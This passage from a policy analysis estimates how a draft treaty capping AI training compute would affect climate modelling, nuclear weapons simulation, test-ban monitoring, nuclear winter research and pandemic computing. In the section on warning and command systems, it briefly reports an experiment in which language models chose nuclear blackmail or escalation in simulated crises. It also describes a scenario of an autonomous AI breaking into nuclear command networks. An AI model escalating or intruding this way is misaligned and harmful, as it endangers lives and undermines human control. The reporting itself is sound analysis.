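Both comparisons use a grid of 1.5 degrees, or about 170 km at the equator, and treat ERA5 as the truth, so they give little evidence of how accurate the forecasts are in a single valley. Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026), in *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, compared wind forecasts with measurements at twelve stations among fjords and mountains. ECMWF's physical model had a slightly smaller typical error, at 2.89 metres per second, than Google's GraphCast at 2.94 and NVIDIA's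 FourCastNet 3 at 2.96. FourCastNet 3 did best in high winds, although all three systems badly underestimated them.

Results for individual extreme events are also mixed. Five days before England's record heat in July 2022, Sonny-ENS predicted temperatures 7.7°C above normal over England and northern France, while ECMWF's physical ensemble predicted 8.8°C, closer to the actual 9.35°C. But Sonny-ENS was much more accurate than the physical ensemble in predicting the position of Typhoon Hinnamnor five days ahead. Learned models are now good enough that restricting them would make some forecasts worse, but physical models are still needed.

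### Training costs and the treaty's bands

Published training times make it possible to estimate where these systems would fall under MIRI's thresholds. The calculation multiplies the number of chips by the training time and the chip's rated 16-bit speed, then by 30 per cent, the same share of rated speed that Sastry and colleagues assume for AI training. For GraphCast, which took four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips according to Colfescu and colleagues, it gives:

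32 chips × 28 days × 86,400 seconds × 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.30 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP

The other training times below come from Cheon and from Rühling Cachay and colleagues, and the rated speeds come from the chips' manufacturers. AIFS-CRPS is an ensemble forecaster that ECMWF developed.

| System | Training, in chip-days | Rated speed per chip, FLOP/s | Estimated training FLOP | Treatment in the draft treaty |
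|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonny-ENS | 2.7 (A40) | 150 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^19 | No requirements |
| U-Cast | 11.8 (H200) | 990 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^20 | No requirements |
| GraphCast | 896 (TPU v4) | 275 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^21 | No requirements, but close to the line |
| AIFS-CRPS | 896 (H100) | 990 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| FourCastNet 3 | 3,328 (H100) | 990 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^22 | Approval needed |

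None of the five would come under the outright ban above 10^24 FLOP, even if its chips had run at full speed. The estimates are less certain near the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which GraphCast would cross if its chips had reached 47 per cent of their rated speed instead of 30. A developer in this position would need an agreed method of counting before starting work, because chip-days and rated speed are not enough to determine how much computation a model used.

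The ban on unmonitored clusters would not stop the smaller projects either. Rühling Cachay and colleagues trained U-Cast on four H200s in under three days, and Cheon used at most two A40s. Even GraphCast's 32 chips are equivalent to only about nine H100s. A university could therefore do competitive weather-forecasting research within both limits. Training FourCastNet 3 on sixteen H100s would take about seven months, so its developers would probably want a larger, monitored cluster.

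Future systems could face the ban, however. FourCastNet 3 uses a grid of about 28 km. If training computation rose in proportion to the number of grid squares, a 3 km version would need almost 90 times as much, or about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers might avoid this by training on small regions or by finding better methods. U-Cast already takes less than a tenth of the computation needed to train comparable systems. Otherwise, developers would need one of the treaty's carve-outs for specialised training.

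### Climates outside the training data

The low training figures for weather models are less reassuring because those models cannot also project the climate of 2100. Weather models can learn from decades of examples, but nobody has observations from a world three degrees warmer. Colfescu and colleagues give this as one reason learned models have advanced more slowly in climate than in weather. A climate model also has to represent interactions between the air, ocean, land and ice over long periods, during which small errors can build up.

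The warming so far already appears to cause errors in learned forecasters. Chen and colleagues cite work by Landsberg and Barnes, who tested two of these models and found that their forecasts for northern winters in 2020–2025 were too cold, resembling the climate of fifteen to twenty years earlier. In their own Norwegian test, Chen and colleagues saw no clear decline in the quality of wind forecasts after the training period. A network may stay accurate in a changing climate for some variables and not for others, and wind is probably easier than temperature.

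U-Cast is a poor candidate for climate work. Its forecasts become unstable after about 20 days, and Rühling Cachay and colleagues warn users not to expect good performance in future climates. Google's NeuralGCM was designed for longer simulations. It keeps the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for processes such as clouds. Its developers reported in 2024 that it could follow the climate for decades but did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The Allen Institute for AI's ACE2, which is fully learned, reproduced the warming of the past 80 years when given the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. But its developers found that its responses were not entirely realistic when they changed one of these without the other, which is a standard way to identify causes.

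Scientists are trying to fix this in several ways. They can build physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, into the network. They can also choose inputs that stay within the range of the training data as the world warms. For example, the amount of water vapour in the air rises steeply with temperature, but relative humidity changes much less. A network that uses relative humidity therefore has to extrapolate less.

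Another option is to train the network on a physical model's simulation of a warmer world. The network could then produce thousands of variations with little computing power, but it would also copy the physical model's mistakes, and someone would have to run the physical model first. Learned weather models also depend on physical models, because ERA5 comes partly from one. A treaty that protected small training runs but made large simulations difficult would, over time, deprive learned models of good training data.

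### What more computing buys

Supporters of kilometre-scale models argue that finer grids change what a model can represent. Klocke and colleagues want to study how afternoon thunderstorms affect forests, and how forests in turn affect the carbon in the air. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* credits fine-scale models with more realistic extreme rainfall and daily weather cycles. Such models can also give useful results for places that a coarse grid hardly represents, such as small islands and mountain valleys, which could help cities there plan their drains.

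The long-run record is less encouraging. Colfescu and colleagues compared 159 climate models from five generations with observations and estimated the computation each needed from its resolution. Error fell by 13.5 per cent for each doubling of computation. To halve the error of the latest generation they analysed, scientists would need 4.8 more doublings, or about 28 times the computation:

0.865^4.8 ≈ 0.5 and 2^4.8 ≈ 28

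At the pace assumed earlier, a fifteen-year freeze on chip designs would prevent five doublings, and by this trend the models would have roughly twice the error they could have had. This estimate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because scientists improved their equations over the same decades, so some of the gains in the trend came from better science rather than more computing. Scientists also use extra speed for things other than resolution. Between the last two generations in the comparison, the computation that a typical model's resolution required only slightly more than doubled.

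Between the first and last generations of models, errors fell by a factor of 3.5 for air pressure and 2.7 for temperature. Errors in rainfall, the variable that farmers and flood engineers care about most, fell by only 7 per cent despite thirty years of bigger computers. This is probably because none of the grids was fine enough to simulate the storms that produce rain, so all the models relied on formulas for them. It is not yet clear how much a finer grid improves projections, and models at 1 to 5 km still need formulas for small clouds and turbulence.

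A model can also match today's climate well and still be wrong about the future. Uncertainty about the coming decades has three main sources: how much people will emit, how the climate will vary naturally, and how strongly it will respond to greenhouse gases. A finer grid doesn't reduce the uncertainty about emissions. To measure natural variation, scientists need many simulations, which leaves less computing power for finer grids. By the cube rule, one 30-year simulation at 1.25 km takes as much computing as 512 at 10 km. A finer grid could reduce uncertainty about the response to greenhouse gases, especially by simulating clouds better, but scientists would need several independent models to tell whether their projections were converging.

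As a middle course, Klocke and colleagues suggest running six simulations at once on JUPITER, three for each of two emissions scenarios, with about 4,000 superchips per simulation. All six would simulate thirty years in about half a year. Three runs per scenario are enough to show some natural variation, but too few to estimate the chance of a rare extreme.

In *The $10 trillion value of better information about the transient climate response*, Chris Hope (2015) used an economic model of climate change to estimate the value to the world of roughly halving the uncertainty about the transient climate response, which is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled if it rises by 1 per cent a year. Better information would let governments avoid cutting emissions too little or too much. Hope put its value at $10.3 trillion if it arrived in time to change policy in 2020, and $9.7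 trillion if it arrived by 2030.

On these figures, getting the information ten years late costs $0.6 trillion, and never getting it costs about seventeen times as much. A short pause that delayed new supercomputers would therefore do far less damage than a permanent restriction that prevented the research. But Hope's model assumes that governments would choose the best policy once they had the information, which is optimistic. It also does not cover how to halve the uncertainty, and a kilometre-scale model might not do it. Scientists will learn something about the climate's response anyway by observing the warming.

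A new supercomputer looks like a worthwhile investment even if Hope's estimate is heavily discounted. A 1 per cent chance of delivering the benefit Hope estimated would have an expected value of about $100 billion, while a machine like JUPITER costs several hundred million euros. This supports protecting climate computing in any treaty, but not necessarily as a way to reduce existential risk, because most of the benefit would come from avoiding ordinary economic damage. The case for cutting emissions already rests on coarse models, basic physics and observations, and local rainfall forecasts would add little to it. Fine-scale models would matter more to existential risk if they revealed a danger of abrupt, irreversible change that coarse models had missed, but nobody can say how likely that is.

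### What AI demand does to scientific computers

Climate scientists have gained much from the AI boom. ICON uses chips developed largely for AI. Klocke and colleagues found that these chips ran the 10 km model about twice as fast as the previous generation. An NVIDIA software tool that records a long series of small tasks and replays them with almost no delay also made the land part of ICON eight to ten times faster. Some ocean models now use JAX, a programming tool that Google created for machine learning.

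The connection is similar in China. *SD3* ran on CNIS, which a Chinese newspaper identified as an AI cluster made by Sugon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026). If AI companies stopped buying new chips, manufacturers would have less money to improve their designs, and climate centres would eventually miss out on better chips even without a legal limit on chip research.

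AI demand also hurts science, because climate centres compete for chips with much richer customers. JUPITER has about 23,500 superchips, while the MIRI proposal would start inspections with sites that hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A manufacturer that can sell everything it makes to AI companies has little reason to offer a weather service a discount or an early delivery.

Manufacturers also design chips for their largest customers, who mostly need low numerical precision. According to NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 can perform about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its general-purpose units, but the newer B300 only a little over 1 trillion. This could affect even a model like ICON, whose speed depends on memory. The B300 can fetch about a trillion 64-bit numbers per second, so arithmetic would limit the speed of any model that did more than one or two operations on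 each number.

Scientists can adapt in some ways. They can still buy the B200, from the same generation, which kept strong 64-bit arithmetic. ECMWF has run its main physical forecasts largely in 32-bit arithmetic since 2021. Programmers can also imitate 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision units, though this works best for multiplying large matrices, which climate models do little of. Rewriting and checking a model with decades of code is slow, and errors that hardly matter in a ten-day forecast might accumulate over a simulated century.

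Limits on AI could therefore help climate science in the short term, if governments gave the chips to climate modellers. The H100 handles 64-bit arithmetic well and is similar to the hardware on which ICON has already run successfully. A site with 100,000 H100s could, in principle, run almost five copies of the 1.25 km model at once, each simulating thirty years in 75 days. The site would need fast enough connections between its chips, enough storage for the results, and funding for the electricity.

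## What computing does for and against nuclear risk

The computers that affect nuclear risk range from some of the largest in the world to a few racks of ordinary servers. Weapons laboratories use the largest ones to simulate ageing warheads, which may help prevent a return to nuclear testing. The organisation that listens for secret tests receives its data no faster than a slow home internet connection would allow. A limit on computing power would therefore affect the weapons laboratories most, but it is hard to tell how much their simulations reduce the risk of war.

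### Simulating warheads instead of exploding them

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Until then, designers had used tests to make up for weak computers. Most American warheads date from the 1970s and 1980s, when the fastest computers were slower than a modern phone. Designers wrote simplified simulation codes and adjusted them until their results matched those of the tests.

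After 1992 the laboratories needed another way to find out whether old warheads would still work. Their programme, called stockpile stewardship, combines simulation with laboratory experiments and the records of past tests. America has the most records because it carried out more than half of the 2,000 or so nuclear explosions in history, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with explosives but don't start a self-sustaining chain reaction. America, Russia, China, Britain and France understand the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) to ban only explosions that produce such a reaction, so these experiments can continue. No experiment reproduces a whole exploding weapon, so scientists combine the partial results in simulations and check the simulation codes against the old tests.

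Ageing makes the calculations harder. Plutonium slowly decays, which damages the metal and leaves tiny helium bubbles in it, and the surrounding explosives and plastics deteriorate too. A new warhead is nearly symmetrical, so a code can calculate one slice and assume that the rest is the same. A crack breaks the symmetry, and if the code then has to calculate a thousand slices, the calculation takes a thousand times as much computing.

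The Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in the mid-1990s to build computers for this. The initiative aimed for 100 trillion operations per second, which its planners thought a three-dimensional simulation of a whole weapon would need. Its first large machine, ASCI Red, reached just over 1 trillion. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Road to El Capitan*, the current machine, El Capitan in California, came online in 2024 with a peak speed of 2.79 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and its purpose is modelling and simulation for stockpile stewardship. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists it at 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer benchmark, about 1.7 million times as fast as ASCI Red.

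El Capitan has 11,136 nodes with four AMD MI300A chips each, according to HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* (2025). AMD rates the chip at 981 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost the same as an H100. The machine therefore has about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 2,750 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If it trained an AI model at 30 per cent of its rated speed, it would reach the treaty's ceiling in less than a day:

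44,544 chips × 981 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.30 ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^24 FLOP ÷ (1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s) ≈ 21 hours

So inspectors could hardly ignore El Capitan, however secret its work is.

El Capitan is small by the standards of AI companies, however. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the two largest AI sites together have 2.1 million H100-equivalents, about 48 times as many as El Capitan. If MIRI's treaty came into effect in stages, El Capitan would be too small to be covered by the first stage.

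The laboratories might also manage with much less computing power. Sixteen H100s can perform about 540 trillion 64-bit operations per second, five times ASCI's original goal. (So MIRI's limit would not keep such simulations from foreign weapons programmes, which was once an aim of export controls on supercomputers.) Scientists use the extra speed to simulate explosions in finer detail and to repeat the same simulation thousands of times with slightly different assumptions about the materials, so they can learn which uncertainties matter.

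El Capitan's peak speed is more than 20 times that of its predecessor, Sierra, according to ExecutiveGov's *LLNL's El Capitan Deemed World's Fastest Computing System*. The laboratories judged the arsenal sound without explosive tests when Sierra was Livermore's best machine, and before that with much slower machines. Freezing computing power at today's level would therefore do less harm than losing the existing machines, although the warheads will keep ageing and the problems may get harder.

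### Would less simulation lead to more testing?

Every year the directors of the three American weapons laboratories report on whether any problem with a warhead requires a nuclear test. They have never publicly asked for one. Without good simulations, a director who found a crack in an important part might be unable to say whether the weapon would still work, and might ask for a test.

The experts Losey (2025) consulted for *Experts* agreed that if America tested nuclear weapons, other countries would probably follow, and warned that testing would give those countries a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, expects a chain reaction of tests that would badly damage the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Simulating weapons instead of testing them would therefore lower nuclear risk indirectly, by helping to prevent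 an arms race.

Some physicists doubt that the moratorium needs such elaborate computing. The laboratories could replace old parts with new ones made to the original design, which past tests have shown to work. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, concluded in 2006 that the plutonium in most warhead types should last at least a century. But some of the original materials and factories no longer exist, so even a faithful copy would differ slightly from the original, and somebody would have to judge whether the differences matter.

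A more political objection is that the same computers help to design new weapons. The United States is developing the W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, and plans to certify it without a nuclear test by basing it on previously tested designs. Better simulation lets designers depart further from those designs. New warheads may have safer explosives, which makes accidents less likely, but they may also encourage rivals to modernise their arsenals. A limit on simulation would slow both the safety improvements and the rivals' modernisation.

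Doubts about the warheads would not necessarily make war more likely. A country that plans to destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike needs nearly all its weapons to work, while a country that only wants to deter an attack needs its enemy to believe that some of its weapons will work. Doubts might therefore discourage a first strike more than they weaken deterrence. But they might also lead America's allies to build nuclear weapons of their own.

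Recent events suggest that politics threatens the testing moratorium more than a lack of computing power does. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) describes a ceremony for the machine. About ten months after that ceremony, in October 2025, President Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, so some people took the order to mean missile tests.

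In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to match the small nuclear tests it accuses China and Russia of carrying out (Tandon, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed warheads expired that month. In March another official told the Senate that the government had not decided what form testing would take, but he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). In October Kimball was still describing a resumption of testing as a threat.

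On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control talks.

The officials want to test because of what China and Russia are allegedly doing, not because simulation has failed. The order came even though America had the best weapons computer it had ever built, so losing that computer would probably not be enough to end the moratorium. Still, opponents of testing in Congress can now argue that America has no technical need for it, and they would lose that argument if the laboratories could no longer vouch for the warheads. The moratorium also protects America's lead in nuclear knowledge, but America would have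 less reason to preserve it if a treaty took away the computing that makes its old test data so useful.

### Supercomputers that are less suited to AI

The damage to stockpile stewardship would depend on which hardware the laboratories could still buy. One possibility is a machine like China's LineShine, which overtook El Capitan in June 2026 and uses only ordinary processors, with no AI-style accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), LineShine runs only 3.6 times as fast when it switches from 64-bit arithmetic to a mixture that includes lower precisions. El Capitan runs about nine times as fast on the same benchmarks. LineShine therefore suits a weapons laboratory or a climate centre much better than an AI developer.

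But LineShine is so large that it could still train a prohibited model. At its mixed-precision benchmark speed of about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, it would perform 10^24 operations in a day and a half, though real training might take a few days. It uses 42 megawatts, compared with El Capitan's 30. Unusual hardware would make cheating slower and more expensive, but inspections would still be necessary.

The laboratories have shown that they can adapt to unfamiliar chips, given enough time. In 2019, when they were planning El Capitan, AMD had almost none of the market for data-centre GPUs and its programming tools were new, according to Sandia News. The three laboratories had to rewrite parts of their main codes for a type of chip that had never powered a production supercomputer. The machine came online five years later, so a treaty that required new hardware within months would be much more disruptive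 than one that applied to the next generation of machines.

### Listening for secret tests

Governments are more likely to respect a nuclear test ban if they expect to catch cheats. Good monitoring can also clear a country that has not cheated, which denies its rivals an excuse to test. Computing lowers nuclear risk in both cases, and the monitoring needs very little computing power.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a data centre in Vienna that collects signals from stations around the world. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations listen to the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound too low for people to hear. Software picks out signals that stand out from the background noise, then works out which signals from different stations could have come from the same event. It uses their arrival times to calculate where and when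 the event happened, and analysts check the results. Most events are earthquakes, which usually produce a different pattern of waves from explosions.

CTBTO's *International Data Centre* puts the average flow at more than 30 gigabytes a day:

30 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.8 million bits per second

At that rate, the centre would take about 640 years to receive as much data as Destination Earth's 5 km climate projection produced. National governments can do some of the processing themselves. *The NDC in a Box waveform data processing tools* (Poplavskiy and Perez, 2025) describes a software package that many countries use to process the stations' data in real time.

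An ordinary two-processor server can perform about 5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so around 800 of them would reach MIRI's limit by the draft's measure. The data centre almost certainly needs far fewer. Old software is a bigger problem for it than a lack of computing power, and *Progress on the modernization of the IDC* (Arnal, Zachar and colleagues) describes a ten-year effort to replace that software.

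More computing power would do little to fix the monitoring system's main weakness, which is detecting very small explosions. For example, according to Tandon, Yeaw says that data from Kazakhstan show a magnitude 2.75 explosion near China's old test site on 22 June 2020, which a large underground cavity probably muffled. In such a cavity the hot gas can expand before it reaches the rock, so it shakes the ground much less. The head of the CTBTO replied that his organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its monitors can only observe explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15,000 tonnes.) An independent study of satellite images found no conclusive evidence of a test either.

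Kimball wants inspections and voluntary openness at former test sites. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows short-notice inspections, but only after it enters into force, and the United States and eight other countries have not ratified it. Physical experiments can also help. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American attempt to learn how a muffled nuclear test registers on monitoring instruments.

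Nuclear test monitoring depends on large computers in one indirect way. A few stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases that leak from explosions. When they find some, analysts trace the material to its possible sources using wind data from weather centres such as ECMWF. If a treaty forced those centres to turn off their supercomputers, the CTBTO would lose some of its ability to tell where the material came from, even if the treaty did not affect its own computers.

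### Estimating what a nuclear war would do to the climate

Climate models help researchers estimate whether a nuclear war could threaten people on the other side of the world, though they can't prevent an attack. Burning cities would produce soot. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can stay for years. Sunlight heats the dark particles and lifts them higher. While it stays there, the soot blocks sunlight, which lowers temperatures and causes crops to fail.

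Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues published the best-known modern calculations of nuclear war's effect on the climate in 2007. In their model, a war between America and Russia produced 150 million tonnes of soot, which cooled the Earth's surface by 7 to 8°C on average. A war between India and Pakistan with a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs produced 5 million tonnes of soot and cooled the surface by about 1.25°C. Some of the same researchers later estimated that famine after the larger war could kill more than 5 billion people.

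These calculations need little computing power. The 2007 model used grid squares roughly 500 km wide. At ICON's estimated speed on a 40 km grid, ten modern chips could simulate the decade after a war in little more than a day, or in less than two weeks if soot and ozone chemistry multiplied the work by ten. MIRI's limit would not stop this part of the research.

The main dispute is over how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere. Robock's team took that amount as an input to their climate model. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot stayed too low to last, and concluded that serious global cooling was highly unlikely.

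Robock and two colleagues objected that the simulation modeled fires in an area like an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that it stopped after 40 minutes. Reisner's team replied that more fuel did not change their conclusion. A separate group at Livermore found in 2020 that fires with little fuel hardly changed the climate, but fires with much more fuel sent soot high enough to cool the planet for several years.

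Simulating fires is much harder than simulating the climate. Suppose that a model divides a 10 km square of city into cells 2 m wide. It would have 25 million columns of cells, about a thirteenth as many as ICON's 1.25 km global grid. But it would need time steps of about 0.01 seconds instead of 10, because sound crosses such a small cell almost at once. If each step took the same work per column, an hour of fire would take 77 times as much computing as an hour of global weather:

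1,000 times as many steps ÷ 13 ≈ 77

Simulating one city fire would take about half an hour on the 20,480 chips that ran ICON, or four weeks on sixteen. This is only a rough estimate, because a fire model needs extra equations for burning. It suggests that a small group could study one fire slowly, but would need a supercomputer to study a hundred cities.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by Congress, found that uncertainty was relatively greater for fires and emissions, and for the effects on ecosystems and society, than for other steps from detonation to impact. The uncertainty also accumulates from one step to the next. The report recommends that researchers compare several models in a coordinated way, as climate scientists already do. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro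 effects*, the Academies also urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. The study did not cover radioactive fallout, and the agency that maintains America's warheads paid for it.

Computing would settle only part of this. Researchers also need to know how much combustible material modern cities contain and which cities an attacker would choose. No simulation can predict how governments would share food afterwards.

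Better simulations of nuclear winter could lower or raise nuclear risk. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the nuclear winter studies of the 1980s had helped persuade him to seek disarmament, and a better estimate could help governments decide how much food to store. But if new simulations showed that a small nuclear war would hardly affect the climate, some leaders might become more willing to fight one. The results also matter for comparing nuclear risk with AI risk, because a nuclear war is much more likely to count as an existential risk if it causes worldwide famine than if most of the deaths occur in the countries under attack.

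### AI in warning and command systems

A limit on AI could lower nuclear risk directly if it kept unreliable systems out of decisions about nuclear weapons. False alarms were a danger before modern AI. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as missile launches. People caught both errors in time.

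*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways AI could make false alarms about missile attacks rarer. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect when a broken sensor was producing unusual readings.

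A system like this can be very small. Training a network with 10 million parameters on a billion examples would take about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per example. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's treaty would start to require approval, so a cap on training would not remove this kind of protection.

The more worrying uses of AI involve judgement, such as deciding whether a launch is a test, an accident or an attack. Agahi argues that an AI system may lack the political and military context to tell. Officials with only minutes to decide may also trust its answer too much. She gives a warning from conventional war, where the American military used AI to find targets in Iran in 2026, and a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. She worries that officials will act on an AI system's assessment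 without checking the intelligence behind it.

General-purpose language models could make this problem worse, because officials can ask them what to do as well as what the sensors show. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports an experiment at King's College London in which advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The report is second-hand, and no real lives were at stake in the simulations. No nuclear power is known to have given an AI system the authority to launch. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on such a model for advice in a crisis.

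A cap on training would not solve this, since governments could keep using the models they already had. It would prevent developers from training more capable models, which might be better or worse advisers. Those models might also be more persuasive, and officials would then be less likely to notice the models' mistakes.

The argument for a cap on computing power is stronger for attacks on nuclear command systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves a government only minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the attack. More capable models would probably be better at breaking into networks, and an autonomous one might do so without orders. A cap would slow this improvement unless better algorithms made up for the missing computation.

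Governments could also address the problem directly by promising to keep humans in charge. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed this principle for nuclear weapons in 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in major military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such a promise wouldn't hold back science, but it is hard to check because satellite images can't show what software a command centre uses. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the latest agreement.

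Inspectors can check limits on computing power by counting chips, but a chip count does not show if an officer is asking a small, legal model whether to launch nuclear weapons. Two measures that The Straits Times describes, a ban on autonomous attacks against command systems and a hotline for AI incidents, would reduce nuclear risk without limiting laboratories' access to chips.

### The uses compared

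The table lists the two parts of nuclear winter research separately, and does the same for small and large AI systems, because a limit would affect them differently. Its last column covers only a cap on AI training, like the one in Article IV of MIRI's draft. The draft's rules on clusters and chip production would also affect the large simulations.

| Use | Likely effect on nuclear risk | Computing scale | Would a cap on AI training affect it? |
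|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile stewardship | Probably lowers it somewhat, by reducing pressure to test, but also helps to design new warheads | About 44,000 H100-equivalents for El Capitan | No, unless the laboratories train large AI models |
| Test-ban monitoring | Lowers it | Ordinary servers, about 30 gigabytes of data a day | No |
| Nuclear winter: climate simulations | Depends on the findings and how leaders react | About ten modern chips for days or weeks | No |
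| Nuclear winter: fire simulations | The same | Very roughly, sixteen chips for a month per hour of fire in one city | No |
| Small AI systems that filter warning data | Could lower it by reducing false alarms, if officials don't trust them too much | Perhaps 10^17 FLOP of training | No |
| General AI models that advise commanders or could attack command networks | Probably raises it | Often above 10^24 FLOP of training | Yes for new models, but existing ones would remain |

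## Computing for pandemics and asteroid impacts

A ban on large AI training runs would still allow most of the scientific computing described so far, because that work simulates physics or trains fairly small networks. Biology is the main exception, since training at least three AI models of proteins and DNA has already taken more than the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty would allow. Planetary defence (finding and deflecting dangerous asteroids) raises far fewer problems, and some of its most important calculations could run on a laptop.

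### What supercomputers did against COVID-19

In March 2020 the American government, IBM and several universities and technology companies took about a week to set up a scheme that lent supercomputers to COVID-19 researchers for free. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, describe the scheme, which they helped to run. The first proposal arrived on 24 March and the first project started two days later. The consortium grew to 43 members, including the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, with more than 600 petaflops (6 × 10^17 FLOP/s) and 50,000 GPUs between them. It supported over 115 projects. An equal share of the capacity would have been:

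600 petaflops ÷ 115 projects ≈ 5 petaflops per project

MIRI's draft would leave about 4 petaflops of 64-bit computing unmonitored, so an average project was close to the limit. This comparison is rough, because the projects did not all run at once and the members kept some machine time for other work.

Many projects used computers to narrow long lists of possible drugs before anyone tested them. A team at Mount Sinai in New York made 35 billion predictions to find about ten promising pairs of drugs. Another team, at the University of Tennessee, identified three approved drugs that stopped the live virus from infecting cells in the laboratory, and two of them were in clinical trials when Brase and colleagues wrote. Other groups forecast demand for hospital beds in California and simulated how the virus drifts around a classroom.

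Brase and colleagues call the consortium's direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". The projects closest to patients did worst, partly because doctors had less experience with supercomputers and patient data were hard to get. The consortium also supported only work that researchers could publish openly, which probably deterred drug companies. Brase and colleagues wanted a permanent successor to the consortium, so their assessment is unlikely to be too harsh.

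Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve* makes the stronger claim that structural modelling of the virus sped up vaccine development. That may be true of later vaccines, but Moderna designed its first one in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome and two months before the consortium existed. Dexamethasone, one of the most useful early treatments, was a cheap old steroid shown to work in an ordinary clinical trial. Computing seems to have helped most where it was closely tied to laboratory work. *What is the role of cheminformatics in a pandemic?* gives the example of the COVID Moonshot, an open search for an antiviral drug. The project's chemists made and tested molecules proposed by computer, and used the results to guide the next round of designs.

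A treaty like MIRI's would not have banned any of these simulations, but it might have delayed some of them. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020) warns that any delay can be critical in a pandemic, and notes that even the consortium took a lot of effort to set up. A group that wanted to train a medium-sized AI model on data about a new virus would first need the inspectors' approval, so the treaty should include a fast procedure for emergencies. But monitored data centres could also speed up the response. Brase and colleagues want a standing reserve of computers, with agreements signed in advance and regular exercises. A government would find this easier to organise if it had already gathered its chips into a few registered sites.

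The treaty's rules would work poorly for volunteer computing. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* describes Folding@home, which splits protein simulations into small pieces that people run on their own computers. Exascale means 10^18 FLOP/s, at least 60 times the treaty's limit for an unmonitored cluster. The draft treaty counts chips that work on a job together as one cluster, so a literal reading would require the volunteers to move their home computers into a monitored facility. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a short exception would fix it.

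### Models of proteins and genomes

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text. Developers hide part of a sequence, the network predicts the missing part, and training adjusts the network to improve its predictions. Genome models learn the same way from sequences of the four DNA letters. Evolution has eliminated most sequences that don't work, so a network that predicts real ones well has learned something about what makes a protein or a gene function.

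The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, trained the genome model Evo 2 on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, estimate its training compute with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per letter:

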